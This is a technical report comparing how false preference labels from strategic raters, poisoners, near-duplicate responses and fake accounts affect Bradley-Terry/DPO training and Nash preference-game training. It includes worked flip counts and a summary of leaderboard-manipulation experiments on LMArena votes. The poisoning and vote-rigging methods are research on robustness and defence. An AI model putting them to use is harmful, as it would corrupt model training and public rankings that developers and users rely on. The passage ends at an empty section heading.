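# False preference labels under preference-game and Bradley-Terry training: strategic raters and data poisoning

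## Two ways to train on comparisons, and three sources of false labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model to human judgement. Raters see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer, and the developer trains the model to give responses like the preferred ones. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Raters disagree, so the training method also works as a voting rule that turns their conflicting choices into one policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research that treats training this way.

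Preference labels can be false because raters make mistakes, because raters lie to pull the model towards their own taste, or because an outsider tampers with the records. The usual training method fits a score to the comparisons. A newer family of methods sets policies against each other in a game and trains towards its equilibrium. The question is whether a false label has less influence under the newer methods. People usually give two reasons to expect that it does. One is a set of theorems about strategyproofness (a rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report). The other is a claim by Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that their own algorithm, which trains a policy against itself, withstands noisy preferences.

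### One prompt, three responses

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Five people name their favourite colour, and the candidate responses are red (a), blue (b) and green (c). Two people rank them a, c, b, and the other three rank them b, a, c. If each person compares every pair, the data contain 15 labels, five per pair. The preference matrix lists P(y≻z), the share of comparisons in which the row's response y beats the column's response z.

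| | against a | against b | against c | sum of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (red) | – | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| b (blue) | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| c (green) | 0.0 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |

The margin of y over z is 2P(y≻z) − 1, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a majority prefers y. Here b leads both a and c by 0.2, and a leads c by 1.

Two eighteenth-century voting rules disagree about which response should win. The Marquis de Condorcet's rule picks b, the Condorcet winner, because a majority prefers it to each other response. The Chevalier de Borda's rule picks a, because it has the highest Borda score, which is the sum of a response's win rates. Score fitting follows Borda's rule and the game follows Condorcet's, and much of a false label's effect comes from that difference.

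### Fitting a score

Bradley-Terry fitting gives each response a score r and models the preference matrix as P(y≻z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. The developer chooses the scores that make the observed labels most likely. To see what those scores reward, take the logarithm of the likelihood, differentiate it with respect to r(y) and set the result to zero. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, that number cancels, and for each response y

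Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y≻z),

where both sums run over the other responses z. On the right stands the Borda score of y, and on the left the total that the fitted scores predict for it. Now add ½ to both sides, for a comparison of y with itself. The left side becomes one and the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher r. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo in 1929; Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, and Ford in 1957.

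In the colour example, the fit gives scores of about 1.55 to a, 1.24 to b and 0 to c (only the differences matter). These scores imply that a beats b in 58% of comparisons, but the true figure is 40%. The fit gets this pair wrong because it matches each option's total wins, and a's unanimous win over c outweighs its loss to b.

Training then turns scores into a policy. The developer maximises the expected score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. The solution, in the notation of *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), is

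π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

When β is small, small differences in score lead to large differences in how often the policy gives each answer. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three colours equal probability, the trained policy answers red about 95% of the time and blue about 5%.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which solves this formula for r and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The developer can then train the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so this report groups it with score fitting.

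The link to Borda assumes that all pairs have equally many comparisons and that each response can take any score. When the numbers of comparisons differ, the equation weights each pair by its count, so whoever decides which pairs the raters see also influences the order. A real reward model also can't score each response freely, because it computes all its scores from shared parameters. Ge, Halpern and others found in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that linear reward models can go against a pair's majority even when all pairs have equally many comparisons. The survey by Halpern and colleagues adds that they can also go against a unanimous preference.

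Some developers also replace each pair's votes with a single majority label before fitting. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which counts how many other responses each response defeats. Swamy and colleagues liken reward fitting in general to Copeland, but their definition sums each row of margins, which amounts to a Borda score unless every margin is −1, 0 or 1.

### A game between two policies

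The alternative, the preference game, keeps the whole matrix. Two players each choose a policy, each policy proposes a response, and the first player gains the margin between the two responses while the second loses the same amount. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train a preference model that estimates P(y≻z) directly from the two responses, then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, each estimate depends only on the labels for its own pair. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that finite data and approximate models weaken this separation.

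An equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can do better by switching to a different policy alone. By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, each player has a policy that secures the value of the game, the best payoff a player can guarantee. The margin of y over z is the negative of the margin of z over y, so swapping the players only reverses the sign of the payoff. The value therefore equals its own negative and must be zero. If both players use a policy that secures zero against every opponent, neither can do better by switching, so a symmetric equilibrium always exists. This is why a developer can train one policy against itself instead of keeping two.

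For the colours, the equilibrium is to answer blue every time. Blue gains 0.2 against both red and green, so a policy that sometimes gives another answer loses on average to one that always answers blue.

Like score fitting, the game usually comes with a penalty. Munos and colleagues subtract τ times each player's divergence from the reference policy from that player's payoff, which they write as a win probability rather than a margin. They prove that this version has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the reason: the penalty makes the payoff strictly concave in one policy and strictly convex in the other. Maximising the penalised payoff shows that the equilibrium policy satisfies

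π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y≻π)/τ),

where P(y≻π) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from π itself.

This formula has the same form as the one for score fitting, but the exponent averages a response's wins over the responses that the trained policy gives, whereas a Borda score averages them over the responses in the data set. A label comparing two responses that the policy rarely gives therefore has little effect in the game, while in score fitting it counts as much as any other label. If false labels have less effect under Nash-style objectives (those whose target is the equilibrium, with or without a penalty), this difference is a large part of the reason.

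The penalty reduces the contrast. With an even reference policy and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy answers blue 64% of the time, red 31% and green 5%. β and τ act on different scales, so setting them to the same value does not keep the two policies equally close to the reference. A theorem about the unpenalised game needs further argument before it applies to this policy.

### Maximal lotteries and cycles

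Social choice theorists knew the unpenalised equilibrium as a voting rule long before it was used to train language models. Kreweras considered it in 1965, and Fishburn independently proposed it in 1984 as maximal lotteries and studied it in more detail. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) lists later rediscoveries by economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists. The machine-learning literature also calls it the minimax winner or the von Neumann winner. Kreweras and several others used only the sign of each margin, so false labels have no effect in their version until they reverse a majority. The version that Brandl and colleagues study, like the preference game, uses the size of the margin.

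If a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. Otherwise the majorities form a cycle, and the rule has to randomise. Suppose a beats b by a margin m_ab, b beats c by m_bc, and c beats a by m_ca, all positive. At equilibrium no response may gain against the policy, so each of the three must break even. For a this means m_ab·p_b = m_ca·p_c, and for b it means m_bc·p_c = m_ab·p_a. With S = m_ab + m_bc + m_ca, the solution is

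p_a = m_bc/S, p_b = m_ca/S, p_c = m_ab/S.

Each response receives a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. If a rater who wants a falsely reports a≻b to help it, the lie raises m_ab and therefore S, which lowers the probability of a and raises that of c. Under score fitting, the same lie would raise a's Borda score.

An example from Munos and colleagues fits the formula and shows why some expect the game to be less sensitive. With the responses relabelled to match, the margins are m_ab = 1/3 − ε and m_bc = m_ca = 1/3 + ε/2, where ε measures a slight imbalance between three groups of raters. At equilibrium, a and b each have probability 1/3 + ε/2, and c has probability 1/3 − ε. These probabilities change smoothly as ε rises through zero, but the response with the highest Bradley-Terry score switches from a to b, and so does the choice of a policy that simply maximises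 the score.

The game's solution changes smoothly in the cycle, but it can also jump in other cases. With only two responses, a maximal lottery moves all its probability from one to the other when the majority preference flips.

Elections seem to produce few cycles. Brandl and colleagues cite strong evidence that most real preference profiles have a Condorcet winner. In one simulation they report, with 15 voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three alternatives to 59% with 50, and a language model chooses among far more than 50 responses.

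### Who gives false labels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The same three criteria distinguish the sources of false labels, with capability here meaning only how many labels a source can falsify.

| Source | Aim | Knowledge | Budget |
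|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | none | none needed | however many labels the error rate produces |
| Strategic rater | a policy closer to the rater's own preferences | their own preferences, and perhaps a guess at the other raters' | the labels assigned to that rater |
| Poisoner | a chosen outcome, or general damage | possibly the correct labels and the training method | a number or share of labels, possibly from many raters |

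Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model strategic raters. Each rater receives a fixed set of comparisons and has a private reward function. An honest rater draws labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities implied by that function, while a strategic rater draws them from the probabilities implied by an invented one. The model does not let raters flip labels after drawing them, because a rater could then gain just by correcting the noise in their own answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) distinguishes raters who can misstate how strongly they prefer a response from those who can misstate only which response they prefer.

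A poisoner does not have to keep up that pretence. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the adversary sees each correct label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most C labels during training. Kleine Buening and colleagues review other work in which the adversary controls a fixed share of the samples and, in one case, can alter the compared behaviour as well as the labels. In practice the categories can overlap, since a strategic rater with many accounts can falsify as many labels as a poisoner, and a poisoner may want the same thing as a strategic rater.

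### Measuring leverage

Leverage is how much a given number of false labels achieves, and there are three reasonable ways to measure it. The simplest is the change in the policy, such as how much probability moves from some responses to others. The second is the manipulator's gain in utility from lying, which strategyproofness rules out. The third is the loss to the honest majority. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the second and third. They compare a rater's expected utility with and without the lie, and they measure damage as the shortfall in average utility from the best available policy.

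The measures can disagree. In the colour example, if two of the three people who prefer blue falsely report that they like green more than red, two of the 15 labels are false. Red's win rates then sum to 1.0 and blue's still sum to 1.2, so score fitting puts blue first. At β = 0.1 the policy goes from 95% red to 93% blue. By the first measure, the false labels have enormous leverage, and by the second, the liars have moved from their second choice to their first. But a majority of the five wanted blue all along. Of the three honest raters, two drop from their first choice to their last and one gains.

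In the unpenalised preference game, blue wins with or without the same two labels. In the penalised game with τ = 0.1, they raise green from 5% to 17% and lower both red and blue, and the liars are worse off than if they had told the truth.

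## How many false labels it takes to change the preferred response

In the colour example, false labels had less effect on preference-game training than on Bradley-Terry training, but other data sets give the opposite result. Which method they affect more depends on how close the top two responses are and how each does against the other responses.

The calculations below use invented data sets with three responses and 100 labels for each pair, 300 in all. They omit the penalties, so score fitting always gives the response with the highest score, and the game gives the maximal lottery. Flipping a label turns "a preferred to b" into "b preferred to a", which changes a win rate by 0.01 and a margin by 0.02.

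### Lowering a rival through a third response

Suppose a beats b by 60 labels to 40, and a and b each beat c by 90 to 10. The Borda scores are 1.5 for a, 1.3 for b and 0.2 for c. Response a is also the Condorcet winner, so both methods choose it. Now suppose a manipulator wants b to be chosen but can change only the labels that compare a with c.

Each flipped a–c label lowers a's Borda score by 0.01 and does not change b's. Twenty flips tie a and b at 1.3, and the twenty-first puts b first, even though no label involving b has changed.

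| Flipped a–c labels | Borda score of a | Borda score of b | Bradley-Terry choice | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.30 | a | a 100% |
| 21 | 1.29 | 1.30 | b | a 100% |
| 41 | 1.09 | 1.30 | b | a 78%, b 2%, c 20% |
| 60 | 0.90 | 1.30 | b | a 57%, b 29%, c 14% |
| 90 | 0.60 | 1.30 | b | a 40%, b 50%, c 10% |

In the game, a keeps probability 1 after 21 flips because it still beats c by 69 to 31. The forty-first flip reverses that majority and creates a cycle. Under the cycle formula, b then has probability 0.02/1.02, or about 2%, and most of the probability that a loses goes to c. Even if the manipulator falsifies every label in which a beat c, b gets at most half the probability, because a still beats b.

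The third response matters under Bradley-Terry fitting because one set of scores has to account for every pair. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) expresses the model's probability that i beats j as a function of the probabilities that i beats k and that k beats j. Multiplying the odds for those two pairs gives the odds that i beats j. The result is very sensitive to changes in the two probabilities when they are near 0 or 1. In one of the paper's examples, i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time, which gives i a 67% probability of beating j. If the fitted probability that i beats k is 99.99% instead, the result rises to 99.5%, and if it is 98.01%, the result falls to 50%.

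If raters never compare a with b, Bradley-Terry ranks the two by their results against the third response, c. When a and b each beat c by 90 to 10, their fitted scores are equal, and flipping one a–c label from a to c puts b ahead. The preference game also needs the rate at which raters prefer a to b, and a developer without direct labels has to estimate it with a model that generalises from other comparisons.

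In this example, the advantage the table shows for the game holds only against someone who can change the a–c labels but not the a–b labels, such as a rater whom the developer assigned only a–c comparisons. Anyone who can change the a–b labels, including a poisoner who can choose any label in the data set, needs only 11 flips under either method. Those flips leave the pair at 49 to 51, which makes b the Condorcet winner and gives Borda scores of 1.39 for a and 1.41 for b.

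### A narrow majority

Now suppose a beats b by only 52 to 48, a beats c by 90 to 10, and b beats c by 60 to 40. The Borda scores are 1.42 for a, 1.08 for b and 0.50 for c, and both methods again choose a.

Three flipped a–b labels turn 52–48 into 49–51. Response b now has a majority over both others, so the maximal lottery switches from always choosing a to always choosing b. Score fitting is affected much less. After the same three flips, a's Borda score is still 1.39 and b's is 1.11. Each flip of an a–b label closes the gap by 0.02, so the manipulator needs 18 flips in total before b leads by 1.26 to 1.24. Flipping other labels would take more, since each a–c or b–c flip closes the gap by only 0.01.

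One per cent of the labels therefore replaces the whole policy in the game, compared with 6% under score fitting. The honest majority for a was only four labels, which limits how much it loses, but the game clearly does worse if leverage is measured by the change in the policy.

### What sets the cost

One identity explains both examples. Write B(a) and B(b) for the Borda scores and m_ab for the margin of a over b. Then

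B(a) − B(b) = m_ab + Σ [P(a≻z) − P(b≻z)],

where the sum runs over the other responses z. With N labels per pair, reversing the majority between a and b takes just over N·m_ab/2 flips. Lifting b's Borda score above a's by flipping the same pair takes just over N/2 times the whole right-hand side, provided the pair has that many labels to flip.

The sum over third responses accounts for the difference. When a and b do equally well against the rest, the sum is zero, which is why 11 flips were enough under either method. When a does better against the rest, the sum adds to its lead under score fitting but not in the game, so score fitting protects a better even if its majority over b is thin. In the narrow-majority example, the sum added 0.30 to a margin of only 0.04. When a does worse against the rest, the sum is negative, and the game protects a better if it has a clear majority over b. For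 example, if a beats c by 75 to 25 instead of 90 to 10 in the earlier data set, b trails by only 0.05 in Borda score, and three flipped a–b labels put it on top, while the game still takes 11.

The number of false labels needed also depends on the adversary's goal. To make a target t the sure winner of the game, the adversary must give t a majority over every other response. If some y still beats t, a policy that always answers y beats one that always answers t, so always answering t cannot be an equilibrium. For each response that beats t, the adversary needs slightly more than N/2 times the margin by which t loses, and the total is the sum of these numbers. Labels about other pairs do not reduce this total.

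Unseating a Condorcet winner takes fewer false labels, because the adversary needs to reverse only its narrowest win. The result depends on the response that now beats it. If that response also beats everything else, it takes all the probability, as b did after three flips. If it loses to something else, the majorities form a cycle and the old winner may keep most of the probability, as a did with 78%. An adversary who wants general damage can cause either outcome by flipping labels on one pair, but one who wants a particular response to be preferred has to check that response's whole row of the preference matrix.

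Under score fitting, both attacks work by changing sums. Flipping a label between the target and the leader closes the gap by 2/N, and flipping a label that involves only one of them closes it by 1/N. The adversary can mix the two kinds and choose whichever pairs are easiest to reach or least likely to attract attention. In the game, an adversary who wants the target to be chosen with certainty has to leave false labels on the pairs the target loses, so an auditor at least knows which pairs to check.

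A response that nearly everyone dislikes needs almost the same number of flipped labels to win under either method. In the data set with the 60–40 pair, making c the sure winner of the game takes 82 flips, 41 against each rival, and giving it the top Bradley-Terry score takes 81. But c appears in answers sooner under the game. Flipping only the 41 a–c labels already puts c in a fifth of the answers, whereas under unpenalised score fitting c never appears until it has the top score.

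### Larger sets of responses

With m responses there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the data set grows roughly as m². Reversing one narrow pair takes the same number of flips however large m is, so the share of labels that must be flipped falls roughly as 1/m². The Borda gap is a sum over m − 1 opponents, so it grows in proportion to m − 1 if the two leaders' average win rates stay fixed. The share that must be flipped under score fitting therefore falls only as 1/m.

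We can quantify this by extending the narrow-majority example so that b has a majority over every response except a. The average win rates are still 0.71 for a and 0.54 for b, and each pair still has 100 labels.

| Responses | Labels in all | Flips to make b certain in the game | Flips to put b on top under Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 3 (1%) | 18 (6%) |
| 10 | 4,500 | 3 (0.07%) | 102 (2.3%) |
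| 100 | 495,000 | 3 (0.0006%) | 1,632 (0.33%) |

The larger Bradley-Terry figures assume that the adversary first flips all 52 labels in which a beat b and then turns to pairs that contain only one of the two.

In the preference game, a tiny share of false labels is enough only when the challenger was already close to winning. A target that loses 60–40 to each of 99 other responses needs 11 flipped labels per pair, 1,089 in all, to be certain of winning. That is 0.22% of the labels, the same order of magnitude as the Bradley-Terry figure. So for a large set of responses, a guarantee that allows the adversary "up to 1% of the labels" means very little unless it also limits how many false labels can fall on one pair.

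Real preference data differ from these tables. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that a language model often generates new responses for each comparison, so each response appears in only one comparison. There is then no majority to count for a pair, and a false label can affect other pairs through the trained preference model.

### The same effect on a public leaderboard

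Rankings of language models provide evidence that votes on third parties matter in practice. On LMArena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) added up to 10,000 strategic votes, about 10% of the total, to a public set of over 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. Most of the added votes did not involve the model they were meant to promote.

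A greedy procedure for choosing votes tries both options on each new pair, recomputes the scores and keeps the vote that helps the target model more. It raised models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. A second procedure, which needs less computation, votes for the target whenever it appears and otherwise for the worse of the two models. It raised models by up to 15 places and brought 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the greedy procedure. Moving up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

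The models that were easiest to move sat just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores. The identity above predicts this, because the number of false labels needed under score fitting is a gap between sums. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing a handful of votes can also change the order at the top. A narrow lead in Bradley-Terry scores is therefore no safer than a narrow majority in the game, although the two methods differ in which leads are narrow.

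Fleisig and colleagues did not try the attack on the live site, and their main results assume that the voter can tell which models wrote the answers. In a separate test, comparing likelihoods identified open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with a precision above 80%, but a simpler similarity test for proprietary models did much worse. A rater who labels training data has an easier task, because they usually want to promote a kind of answer and can read both answers to find it. But the number of strategic votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the data set, and LMArena's main text leaderboard holds more than five million votes. The experiment also did not recompute the ranking as a maximal lottery, so it measures how vulnerable score fitting is but not how much a preference game would reduce that vulnerability.

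### Near-duplicate responses

An adversary may be able to add responses to the comparison set as well as falsify labels. In the earlier data set, a beats b by 60 to 40 and both beat c by 90 to 10. Suppose the adversary adds b′, a copy of b with a typing error. Every rater prefers b to b′, and ranks b′ against a and c just as they rank b. The comparisons with b′ add 0.6 to a's Borda score and 1.0 to b's. Response b now leads by 2.3 to 2.1, so Bradley-Terry fitting chooses it although no label is false.

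The game still chooses a, which beats b′ by 60 to 40 just as it beats b. This is an instance of composition-consistency, an axiom in the paper by Brandl and colleagues. The axiom applies to any group of responses that every voter ranks next to one another. It requires that the number of responses in the group not affect the probability of any response outside it. It also requires the rule to divide the group's probability among its members in the same proportions as if the group stood alone. All raters prefer b to b′, so b′ would get nothing even if the pair had some probability.

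Brandl and colleagues argue for the axiom partly because a central planner might deliberately introduce variants of an alternative. They pair it with population-consistency, which requires that a lottery chosen by two separate electorates also be chosen when the two merge. Under mild technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that meets both requirements. Borda's rule meets only population-consistency. Within this framework, the unpenalised game is therefore the only option for a developer who wants exact protection against duplicates and also wants merged data sets to preserve what their parts agreed on.

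The penalty preserves much of this protection. Two exact copies of a response have the same win rate against the policy, so the penalised equilibrium scales their reference probabilities by the same factor. If the reference policy gives the two copies the same total probability it gave the original, their total probability in the equilibrium does not change either. Adding a paraphrase to the labelled data does not alter the reference policy, but it can alter the scores under score fitting.

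Copies also affect the leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of whichever model helped the target most, giving each copy the same record as the original. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to fourth, and more typical gains were between one and seven. They also tested a version of Bradley-Terry fitting that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It reduced the largest gain to eight places but raised the average gain from 2.74 to 2.81. This version is based on the variant of Borda's rule used in Nauru, where a candidate in rank r receives 1/r points. According to research they cite, voters and candidates in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, have successfully manipulated it in both ways, and the same tactics seem to work far less well in Nauru.

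Procaccia and colleagues call a reward-fitting method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very close to an existing one barely changes the earlier rewards and gives the two close responses almost equal rewards. They prove that the standard method, maximum likelihood with a small penalty on large rewards, is not robust in this sense. Their replacement gives each response a weight equal to the share of the response space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. It then weights each comparison in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. A near-copy and its original split roughly the weight that the original had alone, and the other responses' weights barely change.

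Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris, which were judged by three types of simulated annotators who valued food, art and romance differently. Standard fitting gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but gave art the highest once the data included near-duplicates. The weighted version gave roughly the same rewards on both datasets. They present this as a single illustration and say it does not show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

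The weights depend on a numerical representation of each text and a measure of distance, and an adversary who knows both can look for paraphrases that are far apart by that measure. The guarantee also assumes that a rater's reward changes gradually as the text changes, so that raters split almost evenly between near-copies. The copy with the typing error breaks that assumption. If b and b′ equally split the third of the total weight that b had alone, weighted fitting still chooses b, because its weighted average win rate (counting a response against itself as ½) is 0.683, compared with 0.667 for a.

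Halpern and colleagues note that an imperfect copy, or approximate clone, can also change the game's maximal lottery, however close the copy is. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, proves more generally that no voting rule that follows the majority between two options is independent of approximate clones, no matter how few voters separate them. A 101-voter election from the family used in his proof shows the same problem for maximal lotteries. Fifty voters rank a, b, c; fifty rank c, b, a; and one ranks a, c, b. All but one of them rank a next to b, so the two are approximate clones. With only b and c available, c wins by 51 to 50. When a is added, it beats both others by 51 to 50 and takes all the probability.

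An adversary who favours b's content could exploit this by writing a version that wins over one more voter. But the new response has a real majority over c, so this is the same weakness as in the narrow-majority example, where a tiny change in support reverses a result. The game is much harder to disturb when the existing winner's majorities are wide. Delemazure observes that removing a losing candidate never changes the Condorcet winner. By the same reasoning, adding any number of responses that lose to the current winner doesn't affect the unpenalised equilibrium. Under score fitting, a response that loses to every other response can still change which one ranks first.

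### Fake raters

Composition-consistency concerns copies of responses. Neither method has a comparable property for copies of raters, because both work from the preference matrix, which does not record who supplied each label. Someone who opens extra accounts can add false labels without access to anyone else's labels.

Suppose 100 honest raters each label every pair once, and every fake rater does the same. To make b win in the data set with the 60–40 pair, the attacker needs 11 fake raters under score fitting, all ranking b first and a last, and 21 in the game. In the narrow-majority data set, the attacker needs 18 under score fitting and 5 in the game. To make the unpopular c win in the 60–40 data set, the attacker needs 81 under either method, though under score fitting the right proportion of them must rank a second and the rest must rank b second.

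An adversary who promotes a target in the game by flipping existing labels has to flip some in every pair that the target loses. A fake rater votes for the target in all its pairs, so the number of fake raters needed depends only on the target's worst defeat. It must exceed the number of honest raters times the margin of that defeat. The target that loses 60–40 to each of 99 responses needs 21 fake raters, and it would need the same number if it had only nine rivals. An attacker whose accounts receive only some of the target's comparisons will need more accounts.

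If fake raters outnumber honest ones, no method that uses only the preference matrix can stop the attacker from deciding the result. The attacker can match each honest rater with a fake one who reports the opposite choices, which brings every pair of responses to 50–50, and then use one more fake rater to break the ties.

A defence therefore has to act before the labels reach either method. Fleisig and colleagues recommend that leaderboards block bots and consider requiring voters to log in and verify their identity, so that an attacker needs many people instead of many accounts. They also suggest looking for voters whose choices always help one model, because honest votes on unrelated pairs should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. They would stop users from skipping many comparisons while waiting for the model they want to promote. They concede that strategic voting stays hard to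 detect when an attacker spreads it over a group of users or a user falsifies only some of their votes.

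## How far the policy moves, and how much the majority can lose

A penalised policy starts to shift before the top-ranked response changes, and that change may harm the raters a lot or very little. Leverage therefore also depends on how much each label shifts the policy and how large a majority disagrees with the manipulated policy.

### Near-unanimous pairs

Take two responses, a and b, with P(a≻b) = p. Bradley-Terry fitting sets r(a) − r(b) to log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of p. The policy formula then gives

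log[π(a)/π(b)] − log[π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] = (1/β)·log(p/(1 − p)).

The left side is the log-odds of the trained policy relative to the reference. In the penalised game it equals [P(a≻π) − P(b≻π)]/τ. Counting a response against itself as half a win gives P(a≻π) = π(a)/2 + π(b)·p and P(b≻π) = π(a)·(1 − p) + π(b)/2. Since π(a) + π(b) = 1, the difference is p − ½ for any π, so the relative log-odds are (p − ½)/τ.

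The slopes with respect to p are 1/(βp(1 − p)) for score fitting and 1/τ for the game. Setting β = 1 and τ = 0.25 makes both equal to 4 at p = 0.5.

| p | Bradley-Terry log-odds | Bradley-Terry slope | Game log-odds | Game slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 5.3 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 11 | 1.60 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 101 | 1.96 | 4 |

At p = 0.99, score fitting is about 25 times as sensitive as the game. If the pair has 100 labels, flipping one turns 99–1 into 98–2, which lowers the log-odds by 0.70 under score fitting and by 0.04 in the game. The answers change much less. With an even reference policy, a's share falls from 99% to 98% under score fitting and from 87.7% to 87.2% in the game. Neither method puts b ahead until p falls below ½, which takes 50 flips.

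That weakening matters most when the reference policy strongly favours the response that raters reject. Suppose it gives b 99% of the time, and 99 of 100 labels prefer a. Score fitting with β = 1 raises a from 1% to 50% of answers, and one flipped label cuts that to 33%. The game with τ = 0.25 raises a only to 6.7%, and the same flip cuts that to 6.4%, so the game limits the effect of honest labels as well as false ones. With two responses, the policy's log-odds can move by at most 1/(2τ) from the reference, so even a unanimous vote divides the odds of b by at most 7.4 here.

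A developer can lower τ to give the honest labels more influence. At τ ≈ 0.107, the game produces the same policy as score fitting when the labels split 99–1, and its slope is 9.4 for every value of p. The game is still about 11 times less sensitive than score fitting at 99–1, but it is more than twice as sensitive at 50–50, where a few labels can change which response has the majority.

When all the labels agree, p = 1 and the fitted score difference is infinite, so the penalty has no effect at any β and the policy never outputs b. A pair with only one label looks unanimous, so making that label false moves the Bradley-Terry log-odds from plus infinity to minus infinity, while the game's log-odds move from 1/(2τ) to −1/(2τ). In practice, the values in reward models and DPO stay finite because the models share parameters across responses and train for a limited time.

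### Linear payoffs without a game

The constant slope comes from the linear payoff, and a developer can have it without a game. Gheshlaghi Azar et al., in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced a family of objectives that average Ψ(P(y≻z)) over responses z from a fixed distribution μ, where Ψ is a non-decreasing function, and subtract the usual penalty. The solution, which *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also gives, is

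π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(E_μ[Ψ(P(y≻z))]/τ).

If Ψ is the log-odds function and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the objective is the same as in ordinary RLHF and DPO. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the objective is identity preference optimisation (IPO). With two responses, IPO gives relative log-odds of (p − ½)/τ, the same as the penalised game.

IPO was originally designed to address overfitting. *Alignment For Performance Improvement in Conversation Bots* (2024) attributes DPO's overfitting to the combination of an unbounded Ψ and the lack of an explicit reward model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises IPO because its loss limits how far the ratio between the probabilities of two compared responses can move from the reference, but does not control each response's own probability. The policy can therefore still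 drift when the data contain too few comparisons to determine it.

With three or more responses, IPO and the game differ. If μ gives every response equal weight, IPO's exponent is proportional to the Borda score, up to an additive constant, so flipped a–c labels still raise b's probability relative to a's. The game replaces μ with the trained policy. Munos and colleagues report that an online version of IPO, which draws its comparisons from the current policy, approximates the game's equilibrium.

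A game with a log-odds payoff would not have the constant slope. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that under the Bradley-Terry model this payoff equals the difference between two rewards. Each player then maximises its own penalised reward whatever the other does, which is ordinary score fitting.

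### Near-certain preferences and unseen pairs

When preferences are near-certain, small errors in them can also cause large changes in Bradley-Terry's predictions for pairs that no rater compared. In the earlier example from *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, by Xu and Kankanhalli, i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time. The predicted probability that i beats j then changes about 22 times as fast as the probability that i beats k. A small error can reverse the predicted preference between i and j because the two strong preferences nearly cancel, leaving i and j with similar scores.

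Such cases occupy a small part of the possible range. With the two input probabilities as coordinates in a unit square, the area formula shows that the rate is above 2 on about 7% of the square and above 10 on about 0.3%. But real preferences are not spread evenly over the square, and data sets about safety or factual accuracy may contain many near-certain preferences.

Xu and Kankanhalli also tested the effect in a trained language model. They built data sets of questions about dogs, cats and birds in which the first animal beat the second in 99% of samples. The share in which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and no sample compared the first with the third. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each data set with DPO. A fairly small change in the data sometimes moved the model from almost never choosing an animal to almost always choosing it. Not all of these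 jumps occurred where the theory predicted, and Xu and Kankanhalli suggest the model's existing biases and optimisation difficulties as possible reasons. The experiment did not include a preference game.

They say developers must either accept less robustness or weaken the strong preferences. They think the first option may suit a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and the second may suit a general-purpose model. Choosing τ in the game involves much the same trade-off.

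### A bound on how far the policy moves

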